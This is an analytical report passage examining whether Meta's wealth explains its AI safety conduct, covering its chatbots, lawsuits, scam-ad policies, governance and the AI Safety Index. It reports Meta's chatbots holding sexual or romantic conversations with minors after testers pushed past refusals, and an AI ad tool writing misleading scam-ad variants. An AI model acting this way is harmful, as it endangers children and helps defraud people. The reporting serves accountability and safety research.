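None of these tests measured how often real children had such conversations. The testers were looking for failures, and some pushed the chatbots past a refusal. The one-in-five figure describes how Meta AI handled the testers' prompts about a crisis, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of teenagers' conversations went badly.

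Meta's description of the Journal's tests as hypothetical is hard to accept. People who worked on the characters told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was their main use. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, worried in an email that sexual interactions might become the main use among teenagers. Neither account measures how often minors had such conversations, but both suggest that people inside the company took the possibility seriously.

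Surveys provide only a little evidence about Meta's chatbots and their conversations with minors. Senator Edward Markey (2025) cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and 52% of those used one at least a few times a month. But the figures covered every company's chatbots and every kind of conversation.

At Meta's size, even a rare failure can affect many people. A May 2025 letter to Meta, posted by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), put Meta AI's monthly users at nearly a billion. If, for illustration, 5% of them were minors and one in a thousand of those minors had a sexual or romantic conversation with the chatbot each month, that would involve about 50,000 minors a month, even though Meta could truthfully call it a fringe use.

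Meta has the records to replace these invented numbers with real ones. In 2023, Markey asked the company whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users, and he wrote that Meta ignored the question. How much harm the conversations did is even less certain. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies children and technology at the University of Michigan, told the Journal that it was too early to say much about how chatbots help or harm children, but that unlimited access was risky.

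### What safety staff advised and Zuckerberg decided

The best evidence about Meta's decisions comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025 he won access to records about the chatbots, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported. Meta had objected that there was too little time to produce them before the trial.

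A court filing in January 2026 quoted some of these records. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the exchanges from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its companion chatbots:

- **January.** Ravi Sinha, who led child safety policy, wrote that Meta could not defend creating romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.
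- **February.** An employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But according to a summary of a meeting on February 20, he also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public case based on "choice and non-censorship".
- **March.** Two employees discussed Zuckerberg's decision to reject parental controls. One wrote that staff had pushed hard for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. The messages also mentioned work on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

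The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so its evidence of his views is second-hand. The state's lawyers chose which documents to quote. Stone accused them of cherry-picking and pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg asking for some limits on explicit chatbots and underage characters.

Stone has a point, and it makes the later test results harder to explain. In January 2025, about eleven months after Zuckerberg reportedly asked for those limits, the Journal found Meta AI having explicit conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It also found adults using characters that posed as schoolchildren. Either Meta changed its mind, or it failed to turn its chief executive's instructions into working safeguards. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, supported the second explanation when he told the court that internal documents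 showed Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*).

According to the Journal's sources, Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation, which suited a business selling advertisements to a general audience. At a hacking conference in 2023, people competed to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's proved much less likely to do so than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers later told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. The sources said Meta then made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play, although staff warned that this would expose minors to it.

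In late 2024, Zuckerberg complained again that the chatbots' limits were too strict and that managers were building humanlike features too slowly. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. He first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. After safety staff enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

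The reasons for the looser rules in these accounts include popularity, speed, fear of missing the next big product and a dislike of censorship. Nobody in them, including Zuckerberg, argues that Meta could not afford a safeguard. New Mexico's lawyers would probably have quoted such an argument if they had found one, because jurors would have been appalled to hear it from one of the world's richest companies.

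Meta had spent years deciding which users' posts to remove, where a strict rule can censor people. Evelyn Douek, who studies these questions at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta may have applied habits from moderating posts to its chatbots, even though a chatbot that refuses to flirt with a child censors nobody. If so, Meta's background as a social network partly explains the chatbot rule, and is one of the confounders that make the company difficult to compare with other developers.

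### Inquiries, verdicts and settlements

The leak led to several official inquiries while older social media cases were reaching court. The table separates the two because people often mistake the largest penalties, which came from the social media cases, for punishment over the chatbots. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) opened the Senate inquiry. Torney's testimony records the attorneys general's letter and the inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The New Mexico figures come from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and the settlement figure comes from News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).

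| Date | Action | Main subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Senate inquiry under Josh Hawley | The leaked standards | Demand for every version by September 19 |
| August 2025 | Letter from a coalition of state attorneys general | Child safety at AI companies | Warning to the industry |
| September 2025 | FTC inquiry | Chatbots that act as companions | Inquiry opened |
| March 2026 | New Mexico jury verdict | Misleading users about the risks of Facebook and Instagram | $375 million penalty |
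| August 6, 2026 | New Mexico judgment | Harm to young people, mostly from social media | $567 million fund and new rules, including for chatbots |
| August 26, 2026 | Settlement with 47 states, Washington DC and several territories | Addictive and dangerous social media | Up to $17.1 billion and changes to the apps |

The New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. A judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then heard the second part of the case without a jury and ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they harmed the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay for measures such as screening and treatment. (This is a different case from the Cambridge Analytica one, in which another New Mexico ruling went against Meta in October.)

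In three paragraphs on the chatbots, Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get round its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as intended. He found that Meta should have expected such misuse. A year after Meta deleted its permissive rule, it was required to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots for five years. During that period, it must also prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor.

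He was more cautious about other features. He agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms help make the apps addictive for teenagers, but refused to restrict them. One reason was that the order would bind only Meta, and could badly damage it while competitors kept the same features. He raised no such concern about the chatbot rule, which suggests that he did not expect it to hurt Meta's business much. (He also had legal reasons for the difference, including free-speech protections that apply to how Meta displays other people's posts.)

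Meta's rivalry with YouTube and TikTok also shaped its settlement with the states, which came in the middle of a major test trial. Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) explains that the states will not receive about $5.3 billion until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay a similar amount. Meta announced the deal in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and called on both rivals to join it. Including a separate agreement in Texas, Meta may have to pay about $18 billion in total, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

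These sums mostly concern social media. Only a small part of the New Mexico case was about chatbots, and its penalty and fund together come to $942 million, about eight days of Meta's free cash flow in 2025. On Shavell's theory, wealth makes a company more careful only if it expects to pay for the harm it does. When Zuckerberg was deciding on the chatbots in early 2024, New Mexico had already sued Meta over child safety, and Clegg warned of an "inevitable societal backlash". The prospect of paying was apparently too distant to change the decision.

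### Meta's later changes for teenagers

In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial began, Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version. Senator Markey had asked for a stricter limit in 2023 and again in September 2025, when he urged Meta to keep minors away from all its chatbots. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

In July, Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). This addressed one of the worst failures that Common Sense Media had found, but an alert works only if the system detects the danger.

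Meta added parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app in October. Parents around the world can use it to monitor and restrict what their teenagers do there, according to *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026). *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that parents can see the topics of a teenager's conversations but not the conversations themselves. That seems a sensible compromise, since teenagers may not ask for help if they know a parent will read every word.

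Meta deserves credit for these changes. It told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced 13 safety measures in a year, and Biedscheid found that it had made "significant improvements" to protections for teenagers during the lawsuit. But Meta made most of its known changes to the chatbots after a journalist asked questions or while it was in court. It could have built parental controls in early 2024, when its safety staff asked for them.

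### What a stricter rule would have cost

Tightening the written rule would have cost Meta almost nothing. Reuters sent its questions in August 2025, and Meta had deleted the passages by the time the report appeared on August 14. Enforcing a strict rule costs more, because a company has to retrain the model, build filters and keep testing them. Even so, employing 100 people on this for a year at $1 million each would have cost Meta about 0.2% of its 2024 free cash flow.

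Meta was also spending freely on the same product, paying celebrities as much as seven figures each to use their voices, according to the Journal. It had money for testing too, and spent some of it on other companies' chatbots. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes a project in which Meta's contractors set up dummy accounts and posed as distressed young people. One round, completed in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. If each took five minutes at $30 an hour, the round cost about $112,500, or less than two minutes of Meta's free cash flow that year. Meta may have wanted a benchmark for its own safeguards, but it could clearly afford to run the same tests on its own chatbots.

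The loss of engagement, meaning the time people spend with a product, could have been much larger. If companionship was the main use of the characters, banning romance for teenagers might have removed much of their appeal to that age group. Torney argued that Meta's platforms earn billions of dollars, much of it from teenagers' engagement, giving the company a direct financial incentive to keep them talking. This is a reasonable account of the motive, although the chatbots were not yet very popular in early 2025. Zuckerberg's reported remark about Snapchat and TikTok was about losing a future market rather than revenue Meta already had.

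So Meta had a commercial motive for its permissive rule, but it did not need the money. It made its main decisions about the chatbots in 2024, the year of its highest free cash flow. That makes it harder to defend the sufficiency claim by calling the fear of losing young users a kind of financial pressure.

According to the Journal, Meta's chatbots were stricter in 2023 than in 2024. Meta had more spare cash in 2024, so a shortage of money can't explain why it loosened the rules. If anything, advertising income had encouraged caution at the start, since advertisers don't like to appear beside sexual content. Zuckerberg overrode that caution because he thought rivals might get ahead.

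None of this counts against the pressure claim. The Journal reports that start-ups were filling app stores with sexual companion chatbots while Meta still had strict limits, and a poorer Meta might well have copied them sooner. But the romance rule fits badly with the ranking claim. The Journal found that Meta's position on school-age characters was at odds with those of the free services from Google, which is about as rich as Meta, and OpenAI, which was losing money and relied on investors.

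## Internal records on what safety may cost and who decides

In Meta's records on fraudulent advertising, staff put prices on protective measures and compared them with revenue. Nobody quoted in the released records about its chatbots argued that a safeguard cost too much. The advertising records are only indirect evidence about AI safety, because they concern the business that paid for Meta's AI rather than the AI itself, but they show unusually clearly how the company weighs harm against money.

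### The limit on lost revenue

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described these documents on November 6, 2025, in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta estimated that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta thought its users saw 15 billion of these ads every day, more than four for each person using its apps.

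Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose by acting against suspicious advertisers. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted them could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue in the first half of the year. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. That included revenue lost from both scams and legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake.

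Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), a document for shareholders, reports an operating profit of 41% of revenue for 2025. At that margin, 0.15% of revenue is about 0.36% of operating profit. The $135 million was slightly more than one day of Meta's free cash flow that year. By contrast, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads it thought carried the highest legal risk.

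Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He said the 10.1% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Another leaked figure partly supports Stone. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives set a target of cutting the share of revenue from banned ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the 0.15% limit, so the limit can't have applied to everything Meta did about these ads. It may have covered only one team. Or Meta may have expected other advertisers to buy most of the space that the banned ads had filled, leaving only a small net loss. But in that case, fighting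 scams would have cost Meta little, and it's harder to see why the team had to be so cautious.

Meta's rule for banning advertisers was also lenient. The company banned one only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspects higher prices. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would keep all of them, including about 90 fraudsters, to avoid banning about 10 honest businesses. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspects less competitive in auctions for advertising space, and that in tests, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly. The policy therefore seems to have done some good at a small cost to Meta, though Meta also collected more money from each scam ad it still sold.

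### When Meta paid for more protection

The most expensive safeguard in the documents was checking the identity of every advertiser. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on 2024 revenue, the loss could reach $7.9 billion, bringing the total to almost $10 billion, or about 14% of that year's operating profit. Meta could have afforded this, but it would have been a serious expense, unlike hiring a few more testers for Llama.

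Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan required it and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Elsewhere, staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads and noted that the ads brought in much more.

This is almost exactly what Shavell's theory predicts for a rich company that rarely has to pay for the harm it causes. Meta had the money to verify advertisers all along, but verified them when refusing would have cost more. Stone denied that Meta had a policy of acting only when forced. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now came from advertisers Meta considers verified.

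Verification in one country also moved some of the harm elsewhere. In Meta's tests, scam ads fell by as much as 29% in places that required verification, but Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries. Staff concluded that only worldwide verification would solve the problem. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had reached more than 90% of them by 2025. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google's, a difference that wealth can't explain because the two companies are about equally rich.

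Banned ads made up about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from Chinese companies in 2024, until a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for.

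One document supports the pressure claim. In a plan for the first half of 2023, staff wrote that layoffs had removed everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers and "keep the lights on". This followed a weak 2022 for Meta, so safety work seems to have suffered when the company cut back. But Meta had plenty of spare cash by the end of 2023, and its safety teams, like BP's refinery, were short of resources mainly because the company gave them to other projects. Stone said Meta has since greatly expanded its staff working on scam ads.

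### How far the advertising evidence applies to AI

Banned ads bring in money immediately, so staff can calculate how much revenue Meta would lose by blocking them. Most AI safety decisions don't affect revenue so directly. Meta gave Llama away, so another month of testing would have delayed the release and hurt Meta's prestige rather than its sales. Reuters did not report a similar revenue limit on AI safety work, and it would be a mistake to assume one existed.

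The advertising records are more useful as evidence about motive. Meta was turning down protective measures to preserve revenue when its free cash flow was the highest in its history. This is the incentive to profit, as distinct from need, that the employees' 2024 open letter described. Some people made decisions about both advertising and chatbots. Zuckerberg helped set the approach to scam ads in late 2024, the same year he reportedly pushed for looser chatbot rules.

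Advertising and AI are also becoming harder to separate. In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's defences by placing ads that promised a return of 10% a week. Meta's advertising system offered to improve the ads with AI and produced ten variations, including one aimed at people "tired of living paycheck to paycheck". He declined them, partly because some of the new claims were false. An AI tool with better safeguards would have refused to help, and Meta might have lost the sale. It was worth only about $300, but many advertisers use the same tools.

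### Zuckerberg's votes and the board

Meta has two classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. In April 2026 Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8% of all votes though he owned about 13.5% of the company. He also chairs its board.

If safety staff object to a release, their managers can overrule them, and Zuckerberg can overrule the managers. The board could in principle overrule Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to decide every seat in its annual elections. Meta points out that eleven of its twelve directors are independent, although stock exchange rules don't require a company with a controlling shareholder to have an independent majority. The independent directors have their own leader, who can call board meetings.

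One committee of independent directors oversees the legal compliance of Meta's products, including its generative AI and its protections for young people. Another, which began work in June 2025 and met twice that year, advises on balancing growth against risk. These directors can ask difficult questions and demand information. But a director who wants to stop a launch has to persuade Zuckerberg or defy him, and he can replace directors.

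The board defends the two classes of stock by saying they let managers focus on the long term. That freedom protects Zuckerberg whether he delays a model or rushes it out. It also let him keep raising AI spending after October 2025, when, according to a shareholder proposal in the proxy statement, alarm over that spending cut Meta's market value by $214 billion. Railpen, a British pension investor, warned in its *Pre-declaration* (2026) that such structures can weaken accountability and entrench control.

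A company can shield its managers from investors and still have an outside check. The Future of Life Institute describes one at Anthropic, a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board. The trust has not been tested in a serious conflict, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. At Meta, the power that investors gave up went to the chief executive, and nobody outside the company can use it on the public's behalf.

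Giving that power back to investors might not help much either. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the results of the May 2026 shareholder vote. The last column below estimates how other shareholders voted, assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal, as the board recommended. Both columns leave out abstentions.

| Shareholder proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
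|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26% | 85% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assessment of data protection in AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

Outside investors overwhelmingly wanted equal votes, but most opposed all three proposals about AI or child safety. None of the three would have passed even if every share had carried one vote. Some investors may have cared about the problem but considered another report useless. Jensen worried that managers with spare cash could escape scrutiny from investors, but these investors don't seem to have been eager to scrutinise Meta's safety work.

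Shareholders can also sue. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of claims that they had failed to protect the company from privacy violations. This was a limited outside check because it came years after the events and concerned losses to Meta rather than harm to users.

### Changes to the safety and risk teams

Meta has reorganised its safety staff several times, usually giving speed or closeness to products as its reason:

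- **November 2023.** Meta splits up its Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in AI systems. Most members move to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta says this will bring them closer to the development of its products.
- **Spring 2025.** Meta begins automating up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, tells staff that the aim is to simplify decisions.
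- **October 2025.** Meta cuts about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, explaining that smaller teams can decide faster. It also cuts more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, on the grounds that automated checks have replaced much of the manual work.
- **April 2026.** Meta names a Director of Alignment and Risk in its new safety framework, without giving a reason. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute, Meta later lists a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security, but not how many people work in them.

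A company can break up its central safety team without doing less safety work. Specialists who sit with engineers may notice problems earlier, and a separate team is easy to ignore. But the specialists may end up working for a manager whose main goal is to launch the product, which makes it harder for them to object.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe the change to risk reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before Meta could send it to billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person may still review a project that involves new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether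 to ask for a human review.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But Allyn and Bond found in the documents that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked it. Her argument has grown stronger as AI has improved, and an AI reviewer today may well catch risks that a tired person would miss.

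The weaker part of the plan is letting product teams decide when a human review is needed. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta does judge them on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said such self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises."

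The changes were also less sweeping in Europe, where Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about products and user data. The European Union has strict rules for online platforms. Meta had the same wealth on both sides of the Atlantic but faced different laws, so one would expect this regional difference if enforcement affects safety conduct more than spare cash does.

### Employees who speak out

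Staff who lose an internal argument can try to warn outsiders, but Meta has made this risky. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, claiming that she had broken an agreement not to disparage the company, which she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, and her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

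An engineer worried about a dangerous model will notice what happened to the book's author, even though the dispute is about a contract and the book is not mainly about AI. A $50,000 penalty can frighten almost any individual, while the cost of enforcing the agreement is negligible for Meta. Wealth may make safety conduct worse in this respect, because a rich company can afford to pursue its critics. The US National Labor Relations Board had earlier ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal because they were too broad.

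Meta's written policy is much better than this record suggests. The Future of Life Institute gave it 4.7 out of 10 for quality, not far behind the 5.4 to 5.7 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received. Meta was the only company to earn points for training its staff in how to report concerns, and it scored full marks for protecting people who report violations of its AI safety framework. But it scored zero for stating that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety warnings, while those three rivals scored between 7 and 9. (A zero can also mean that the institute found no information, and Meta doesn't publish its full whistleblower policy.)

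Fear of legal action could be one reason no current or former Meta employee openly signed the 2024 letter. Meta's staff may also have been less worried than OpenAI's, or may not have known the organisers. California's SB 53 now protects reports to the authorities, but doesn't give employees a general right to criticise the company in public.

### What leaks leave out

Leaked and litigated records overrepresent bad decisions. An employee who sees Meta delay a product for good reasons has no cause to call a reporter, and lawyers suing the company look for documents that will help them win. Reuters reported some evidence in Meta's favour, including ambitious targets for reducing scams and managers congratulating staff who had met them, but readers cannot know how many similar documents have not leaked.

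Suppose two companies each make 1,000 safety decisions, and the first makes 50 bad ones while the second makes 200. If one bad decision in ten becomes public, but only one good decision in a thousand, the public will hear about five bad decisions and one good one at the first company, and twenty bad and one good at the second. Both companies will look terrible, although the first got 95% of its decisions right.

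The number of leaks is more informative than the proportion that are bad, but it also depends on how many people are looking. Meta has billions of users, tens of thousands of employees, and several governments suing it, so its mistakes are unusually likely to become public. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or internal leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but their staff may have had nothing to report, or no safe way to report problems. Leaks are therefore poor evidence for ranking developers.

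Some leaked evidence is less likely to be unrepresentative than a remark in an email. The 95% rule applied to advertisers generally, and the estimates of banned advertising covered Meta's whole business. Those estimates can still be wrong. Staff asking for a bigger budget have a reason to exaggerate, and Meta may be right that the 10.1% figure was too high. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing the lower figure it says it has.

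Selection bias in the leaked records also matters less for the claim that wealth is sufficient for good safety conduct. If many good decisions had never leaked, they would improve Meta's average, but Meta would still have dropped protections it could afford.

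## Scorecards comparing Meta with other AI developers

Scorecards are better than leaks for ranking developers because their compilers judge every company by the same criteria. The broadest one that covers Meta is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has published it four times since November 2024.

### How the index works

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They used model cards, safety frameworks, research papers and news reports, and sent each company a questionnaire, which Meta and four others answered. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models.

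Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded the companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. For current harms, a C means that moderate failures happen occasionally and serious harms are mostly controlled, and a D means that failures are frequent and serious harms are poorly controlled.

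The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, then averaged the six domain scores. The domains count equally, so the ten indicators on information sharing have the same total weight as the four on existential safety, which concern keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Score | Grade | Who pays for its AI |
|---|---|---|---|
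| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Investors and customers |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Google, mostly from advertising |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Meta, mostly from advertising |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Investors and customers |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Alibaba, from online shopping and cloud computing |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Investors, then SpaceX from February 2026 |
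| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | A hedge fund |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Investors and customers |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text and a C in its table. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the C fits the score.)

### Meta's grades and the reasons for them

The reasons below come from the reviewers' comments and the grading sheets that the institute gave them. Google DeepMind's grades are alongside for comparison.

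| Domain | Meta | Google DeepMind | Main reasons for Meta's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | C+ | More internal and external tests than before, but none for manipulation |
| Current harms | D- | C | Sexual chatbots open to minors; the $375 million New Mexico verdict |
| Safety frameworks | C- | C | Strong threat modelling, but weak on chemical and biological risks |
| Existential safety | F | D | First signs of engaging with the risks, but no grants or mentoring for outside researchers |
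| Governance and accountability | D+ | C- | Reasonable whistleblowing policy, but legal action against a critic |
| Information sharing | D+ | B- | Weak disclosure and opposition to safety regulation, though a softer attitude since its change of leadership |

The letter grades round scores down, so they make Meta look slightly worse than its overall score of 1.32 does. Converting its six letter grades back into numbers gives an average of 1.05. An F can represent a score of almost 0.7, and Meta's F for existential safety probably isn't a zero.

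Meta's D+ for risk assessment looks a little harsh. Neither its sheet nor OpenAI's lists manipulation tests, yet OpenAI got a C+. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review or paid for an independent audit of its safety tests. Meta hired many outside testers for its model, Muse Spark, including Apollo Research for deception, Irregular for hacking and SecureBio for biological risks. It finished those tests before using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI finished its tests after its model was already in wide internal use.

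However, one of Meta's outside testers was Scale AI, which Meta backs financially and Alexandr Wang used to run. Meta didn't specify its financial ties to any of the testers. The institute also praised Meta for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that cover catastrophic risks, but its own grading sheet describes the programme for Meta AI as limited to privacy and security flaws.

The D- for current harms is easier to defend. Meta's record on chatbots and children was about as bad as any other developer's record in that domain, except xAI's. xAI's Grok chatbot had produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children.

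### From an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026

Meta came last of six companies in the first edition, with an F and a score of 0.65. It had a D by December 2025 and scored 1.32 in July 2026, just over the 1.3 needed for a D+. That is about double its first score, but the two scores are not strictly comparable.

The institute added two indicators in 2026, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. Both belong to the current harms category, where Meta did badly, so they may have hidden some of its improvement. The first panel also had seven members, according to the institute's list of past editions, but some of them were different people. With so few reviewers, one generous or severe newcomer can change a score.

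Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth was also partly due to its rivals doing worse. Between December and July, xAI fell from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh, and Z.ai and DeepSeek also declined. Meta could have gained a place or two without improving its own score.

Even so, the improvement is probably real, because it matches changes that outsiders can check, such as Meta's fuller safety framework. The timing fits poorly with the financial-pressure hypothesis, since Meta got its F in the year of its highest free cash flow and its best grade when that cash flow was shrinking quickly.

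### Rich companies and those that need investors

The index can also be used to test the ranking claim, that money explains most of the differences between developers. The simplest test is to group the companies by how they pay for AI and compare the groups' average scores.

Google, Meta and Alibaba belong in the rich group because each can pay for AI with profits from an older business. Meta still had plenty of free cash flow in the first quarter of 2026, the last full quarter before the institute stopped collecting evidence. All three were spending heavily on data centres, so "rich" here refers to their profits, not their leftover cash.

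OpenAI and Anthropic had fast-growing sales but still needed investors to cover their costs. Z.ai was losing money when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Mistral is a much smaller start-up that also relies on investors, and defence work brings in 10% to 15% of its revenue.

Two companies are harder to place. DeepSeek's hedge fund frees it from the usual search for investors, but the fund is private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much money it can spare. Elon Musk's xAI joined his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Much of the conduct behind xAI's grade came before the deal, including its safety framework and the start of the scandal over Grok's images, so xAI fits better with the companies that needed investors.

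With DeepSeek left out, the averages are:

- **Rich companies:** (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87) / 3 = 1.40
- **Companies that need investors:** (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.65 + 0.33) / 5 = 1.36

The difference of 0.04 is tiny, since neighbouring grades such as D and D+ are about 0.3 apart. It also changes sign easily, as the next table shows. The last column uses unrounded averages.

| How to count the doubtful companies | Rich | Need investors | Difference |
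|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek left out | 1.40 | 1.36 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek as rich | 1.17 | 1.36 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek as needing investors | 1.40 | 1.21 | +0.19 |
| xAI as rich, DeepSeek left out | 1.21 | 1.54 | −0.33 |
| xAI and DeepSeek both as rich | 1.06 | 1.54 | −0.47 |
| xAI as rich, DeepSeek as needing investors | 1.21 | 1.32 | −0.11 |
| Anthropic as rich, DeepSeek left out | 1.72 | 1.04 | +0.68 |

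The last row moves Anthropic to the rich group because its share listing in November 2026 makes it hard to describe as short of money now. The institute graded it on evidence from before the listing, so grouping it with companies that need investors is reasonable for this edition. But it had already completed a very large fundraising round in February, and someone who classifies companies by cash in the bank could fairly call it rich. Moving this one company produces the biggest gap in the table, in favour of the financial-pressure hypothesis.

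The scores vary far more within each group than between them. The rich companies range from 0.87 to 2.01, and those that need investors range from 0.33 to 2.66, which includes both the best and worst scores of the nine. In the first calculation, group membership explains less than 0.1% of the variation in scores. Of the 56 possible sets of three from the eight companies in that calculation, 26 have an average of 1.40 or more.

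This comparison counts against the ranking claim, at least if wealth means having a profitable parent company or older business. It doesn't refute the pressure claim, because eight companies are far too few to rule out a moderate effect of money, and it doesn't show how Mistral would behave with Google's profits.

### Other ratings and tests

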